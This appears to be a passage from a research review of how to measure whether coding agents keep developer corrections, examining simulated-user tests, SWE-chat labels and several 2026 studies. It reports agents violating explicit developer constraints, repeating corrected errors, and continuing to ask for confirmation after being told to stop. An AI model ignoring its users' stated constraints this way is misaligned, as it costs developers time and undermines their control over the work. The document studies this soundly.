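**Unprompted reminders.** A simulated user that knows the whole list of preferences may mention pnpm again while asking for the chart. The run then tests a fresh instruction. Suppose this happens in a share *q* of runs, and agents that get the reminder comply as often as in the restated-correction condition. The measured score is then

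*R*measured = *R* + *q*(1 − *R*).

If the true score is 0.57 and 30% of runs contain a reminder, the measured score is 0.70. Kim and colleagues measured early and unwanted requests but did not count how many repeated an earlier correction, so *q*, the share of runs with a reminder, is unknown for their simulators. A tester can measure *q* by searching the user's messages between the correction and the probe. Scripting those messages avoids the problem.

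Some tests measure how often an agent repeats an error by counting the simulated user's objections, so they leave out any error the user misses. If an agent repeats an error ten times and the user notices six, the test records six. The undercount also differs between agents, since an error in a long command log is easier to miss than one in a reply. A missed error can also change the agent's later behaviour, because its history then contains the wrong action without an objection. The passive replies in SWE-Together show that simulated users sometimes stay quiet when people would speak, but they don't show what share of repeated errors simulated users miss. Checking the command log with a program gives a count that doesn't depend on what the simulated user notices.

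A simulated user that adapts to the agent, like those in the TellOnce experiment by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, will correct a weak agent more often than a strong one. If one agent breaks the pnpm rule once before the delay and another breaks it four times, the second has been corrected four times, which may help it remember. If the second agent then complies in 75% of probes and the first in 70%, the weaker agent appears to have the better memory. Wu and colleagues measured unequal amounts of correction directly, and ConPact showed that repeating a rule helps it survive compaction. The claim that these two effects combine to distort comparisons between agents is an inference. Reporting compliance separately for each number of earlier corrections would show whether they do.

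**Corrections without an error.** A fixed script gives every agent the same correction, so an agent that already used pnpm will receive a complaint about something it didn't do. The test then measures whether that agent retains a standing instruction rather than a correction. The agent may also look for the supposed mistake and break something that worked. Unwarranted corrections are easy to count from the log, but their effect on later compliance is untested. Excluding the runs without an error would leave each agent with a different set of tasks, and the strongest agents would usually be left with the hardest ones.

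A tester can avoid most of these problems by combining existing methods. Every agent starts from the same saved error, as in the experiment by Dokme and colleagues, and receives the same correction, so the number of corrections and how well they fit the error stay constant. A script then fills the delay without mentioning the rule, and a program checks the agent's response to the probe. To get realistic wording, the tester can show the saved error to several people, ask each what they would type, and use their exact messages. This doesn't capture how people react to the agent's later work. For that, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the agents rank in the same order.

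## Counting repeated corrections in recorded sessions

Researchers who use recordings of real coding sessions don't need a simulated user, because the recordings contain complaints from developers who wanted the work done, in their own words. But the researchers can't choose the probe or the delay before it, and have to find both in what the developer did next.

### Violations per occasion

To measure how often the npm error comes back, a researcher would:

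1. Find the correction, "Don't use npm here, use pnpm," and check that the agent really had run npm.
2. Define the error that the correction covers, such as installing a library with npm in this project.
3. Find every later occasion on which the correction applied, whether or not the agent followed it. Here, that means every later installation of a library in the project.
4. Divide the number of occasions on which the agent ran npm by the total number of occasions.

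The third step takes the most work, because users rarely comment when an agent gets something right. Searching for complaints finds only the violations that somebody noticed. Zhou and colleagues collected 142 violations of earlier corrections, which show that corrected errors return. Their collection can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because it leaves out the times when the agent complied.

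Counting violations per session is easier but can reverse the result. In this invented example, each agent works for 20 sessions after the same correction:

| | Occasions | Violations | Violations per session | Violations per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, building new features | 40 | 8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Agent B, mostly fixing bugs | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 80% |

When agent B needs a library, it repeats the error four times as often as agent A. It has half as many repeats per session only because it seldom needs a library.

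Even a rate per occasion means little without a baseline. *PRECEPT* (2026) measured how often coding agents reintroduce a type of security vulnerability that they have already fixed. In a new session, they did so in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never fixed it, so the earlier fix made no detectable difference. While the fix was still in the conversation, however, recurrence on closely related tasks fell by about 20 percentage points.

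Logs rarely contain a control group like this. Using the agent's error rate before the correction instead overestimates how often it errs without one. Users correct agents just after an error, so the period before a correction always contains at least one error.

Raw logs can also contain the same event more than once. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, found that Claude Code's logs repeat earlier events each time a session is compacted. A researcher could therefore count a single npm command as several recurrences unless they use the events' unique identifiers to remove the copies.

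### SWE-chat and its pushback labels

*SWE-chat* is the largest public source of such recordings that also links sessions to the resulting code. It collects them from public repositories whose developers use Entire.io, a tool that logs coding sessions and records which committed lines the agent wrote. The dataset keeps growing, so its figures depend on the release:

| | April 2026 release | September 2026 release |
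|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Share of data from Claude Code | About 85% | 68.8% |
| Turns after which the user pushed back | 39% | 45.7% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | 4.5% |

The higher pushback rate in September doesn't show that agents got worse. The April figure covers only Claude Code, the two releases use different repositories, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September in the later release.

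A language model assigns each user message one of four labels, based on the message and the conversation before it. A "correction" redirects the agent or supplies missing information, a "rejection" refuses or reverts the agent's work without explaining what to do instead, and a "failure report" says something doesn't work. Everything else is "non-pushback".

The correction label is broader than the term as used here because it includes changes of mind. "On second thought, skip the tests" counts, although the agent did nothing wrong by writing tests. Many of the other pushback messages contain no rule that an agent could retain. For example, "I get a 404 now" reports a fault but doesn't tell the agent how to act in later work.

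The labels are also unreliable for individual messages. On 100 messages that people had labelled, the model chose the right one of the four labels 67 times and correctly separated pushback from other messages 79 times. Two people labelling independently agreed on the four labels in 89% of cases and on pushback in 94%. A recurrence involves at least two messages, the original correction and the later complaint. At 67% accuracy, the model would label both correctly only about 45% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

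The labels also don't record whether two messages concern the same error. A user who writes "same error, try again" three times in ten minutes is waiting for one fix, and none of those messages is evidence that the agent forgot a correction. The pushback rate varies with the type of work. In the September release, it reached 74% for messages about user interfaces. A developer who moves from interface design to other work may therefore complain less even if the agent has retained nothing.

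The dataset can support a proper count because it includes the agents' commands, and 78% of the 589 users in the September release contributed more than one session. A researcher could follow one user's corrections across sessions and search the command logs for later occasions when those corrections applied. The analysis of constraints that summaries had dropped did this on a small scale, counting violations only when a constraint became relevant again.

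### What 20,574 sessions recorded

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of complaints about coding agents. It combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, from the period of the April release, with 14,789 sessions that developers exported using a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub. The 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories.

Tang and colleagues looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed such episodes, with supporting quotations and turn numbers. Many of these were false positives, in which the model flagged behaviour that the developer had accepted or a failure to do work that may have been done but not logged. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and kept 16,118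 of the 29,896 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

Agents violated an explicit constraint from the developer in 38.33% of the episodes. This was the most common of the seven kinds of problem, and its share was 49.49% in command-line tools and 32.26% in code editors. Some agents kept asking for confirmation even after the developer had told them to stop and complained repeatedly.

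These figures are shares of episodes in which something went wrong, so they don't measure how often agents violate constraints. They also count breaking a constraint the agent had just received the same as breaking one it had broken before. GPT-5.4 labeled the cause of each episode and attributed only 4.30% to the agent losing earlier context. But the most common label, at 36.49%, was a general failure to follow instructions, which could include cases where an old correction no longer influenced the agent. The cause labels matched the experts' in 72% of the cases checked.

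In the same study, explicit correction by the user preceded 91.49% of visible resolutions, but only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution. The 91.49% therefore describes about 1,376 episodes, or 8.5% of the total. In episodes without a visible resolution, the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. The study's definition also pushes the figure up, because it counts an episode only if the developer objects, which leaves out mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before the developer comments.

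Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Part of this fall may reflect a shift towards command-line tools, which had 0.051 episodes per message compared with 0.132 in editors. Meanwhile, the share of episodes involving constraint violations rose, both in editors and on the command line. The number of these episodes per message could still have fallen. For example, if all episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages while the share involving violations rose from 30% to 45%, the number involving violations would fall from 30 to 27. The trend suggests that agents have improved less at respecting constraints than at other things, such as writing code that works.

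### Why problems in adjacent sessions don't prove forgetting

Tang and colleagues also compared consecutive sessions in the same repository. The probability that a session had at least one episode was 0.519 if the previous session had any and 0.336 if it had none.

This looks like evidence that agents don't learn from complaints, but differences between repositories could produce the same gap. Suppose that half of all sessions come from repositories where 60% of sessions contain an episode, because the code is difficult or the developer is demanding. The other half come from repositories where only 20% do. Suppose also that no session affects the next. The probability of an episode after a session with one is then

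(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.50,

and after a session without one it is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

These invented repositories almost reproduce the observed gap, although nothing carries over from one session to the next.

To see whether the same kind of problem tends to return, Tang and colleagues calculated the lift:

lift = P(problem *B* in the next session, given problem *A* in this one) / P(problem *B* in the next session)

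If faulty code appears in 20% of next sessions overall but in 32% of those that follow a session with faulty code, the lift is 32/20, or 1.6. A lift of 1 means that the second problem is equally likely whether or not the first occurred. For all seven kinds of problem, the lift for the same kind recurring in the next session was above 1. It was highest for malformed commands and other errors in operating tools, at 4.10, followed by faulty code at 1.61, so the lift for constraint violations lies between 1 and 1.61.

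The calculation includes only pairs in which both sessions had an episode. If a developer corrects an agent on Monday and has no complaints on Tuesday, the pair is excluded, even though the agent may have retained the correction. The lift therefore shows which kind of problem occurs when something goes wrong again, but not how often that happens.

Lifts are also hard to compare across problems. A problem that appears in half of next sessions can't have a lift above 2, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Rare problems, such as malformed commands, can have much higher lifts.

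Two problems of the same kind needn't involve the same correction. An agent that runs npm on Monday and commits code without permission on Tuesday has violated a constraint in both sessions, but it may still have retained the correction about npm. The high lift for malformed commands could also be due to the developer's setup. In one episode, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, didn't accept. The next session probably ran on the same computer, where the same mistake was possible. Repeating that error after a complaint would be a real recurrence, but the lift doesn't distinguish it from a different malformed command.

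Consecutive sessions in a repository may involve different developers or different agents, so the agent in the later session may never have had access to a correction made in the earlier one.

### Zero recurrences in 74 session-exposures

Tracking specific errors avoids much of this ambiguity. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) did this in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, working on a platform of more than 35 connected services. When a reviewer's comment identified a mistake that might happen again, the team added a rule to an instruction file that agents load at the start of every session. For example, one rule told agents not to close a network client that another part of the software manages. Agents also went through a checklist of past mistakes before submitting code.

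Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the team tracked nine classes of error. For each class, they counted every session after the rule was in place as one session-exposure. There were 74 session-exposures, between six and ten per class, and none of the errors recurred.

Four of the nine classes had eight exposures. If an error recurs with probability *p* in each session, independently, the chance of seeing no recurrence in eight is (1 − *p*)⁸. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

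*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

An agent that repeated the error in 31% of sessions would have a 5% chance of showing no repeats in the recorded sessions. That makes 31% the one-sided 95% upper limit on the repeat rate. A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 37%.

Pooling all 74 exposures gives a much lower limit, about 4%, but this assumes that the exposures are independent and that every error is equally likely to return. A single session can count as an exposure for all nine classes, and the 74 exposures come from at most ten sessions. If the agent was unusually careful or had little to do in one session, that affects many exposures.

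An exposure also doesn't always give the agent a chance to repeat the error. Only four of the 11 sessions consisted of writing new code. Three were code reviews, two were incident investigations, and two were architecture and maintenance work. An agent investigating an outage may have no reason to create a network client, so it can't close one incorrectly. If only four of a class's eight exposures gave the agent a chance to make the error, the limit rises from 31% to 53%.

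Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge having no control group. An agent that makes a given mistake in 5% of sessions has a 66% chance of avoiding it for eight sessions in a row, even without a rule. Their result is encouraging for short rules that agents see in every session, but weak evidence of how much those rules help.

### A ledger full of recurrences

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the developer Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) kept a similar log of 118 failures, mostly over six weeks, by agents that maintained his personal records and scripts. After a fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur in eight. The outcome of the other 71 was unknown.

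The recurrence rate is 83% if those unknown cases are left out, but could be anywhere from 33% to 93% of all 118 failures, depending on how many of the unknown cases recurred. Leaving them out exaggerates the rate, because a recurrence counted as soon as it happened, while a failure counted as fixed only after at least seven days without recurring. For 53 of the unknown cases, fewer than seven days had passed.

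Many of these recurrences also have little to do with retaining a correction. In 57 of the 118 cases, the fix only repaired the affected document and added no rule or check for the future. The largest category, outdated documentation, was so broad that a recurrence was almost inevitable. Each new check blocked one form of outdated text, and another form appeared within nine days. If any outdated statement counts as the same error, the agent failed repeatedly, even though each check may have always stopped the particular kind it covered.

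Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five of the failures from saved copies of the project, with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. In three, the failure didn't occur in any run, even without the fix. In the fourth, which required updating counts in the documentation, it occurred in all three runs without the fix, an automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Three runs per condition can't rule out an occasional failure, but the replays show that when an error disappears from a log after a correction, the model may have stopped making it for other reasons.

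### What logs leave out

The effect of changing models is especially hard to separate from retention. Suppose a developer corrects an agent for using npm in March, switches to a newer model in April, and never sees the agent use npm again. The agent may have kept the correction, or the new model may check which package manager a project uses before it installs anything. The SpecStory exports, which make up most of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, don't record which model the agent used.

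Developers also fix many errors without complaining to the agent. Someone who sees a stray npm file may just delete it, and a count of complaints will then include that occasion as a success or miss it. SWE-chat links sessions to committed code, which can reveal some of these repairs. In the April release, users deleted 42.2% of agent-written code before committing. However, a deletion isn't necessarily an objection, and it doesn't show why the user removed the code.

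Recorded sessions can miss users who give up. SWE-chat receives a session only if the user commits something, so sessions in which the user abandons all the agent's work may be missing. These probably include some of the worst failures to follow corrections. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) had the same difficulty in studying users' repeated mistakes. None of the 62 people who had asked a text-only chatbot for an image or other non-text output did so in a second conversation. They may have learned that it couldn't produce such output, or they may have stopped using it.

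Other users write the correction into a file. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers said they had changed an agent's rules to correct its errors. Once the pnpm rule is in CLAUDE.md, later compliance shows that the agent follows the file, but not whether it would have retained the correction on its own. Some users may instead add "with pnpm" to every request, and each success in the log then follows a fresh reminder.

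Finally, an occasion to apply the correction may never arise. A project that needs no more libraries will show no recurrences, even if the agent has forgotten the correction. Every entry of "no recurrence" should therefore include the number of occasions, and an entry with zero occasions should not count as evidence either way.

A team can collect better evidence by deciding in advance what it will look for. *HERA (2026)* describes an agent that measures quantum devices. Its operators log every change to its instructions, along with what should happen in a later session if the change worked. After every session, a second agent checks whether each past problem stayed fixed, was partly fixed or recurred. If the log also marked sessions in which the problem had no chance to occur, a team could use it to count violations per occasion.
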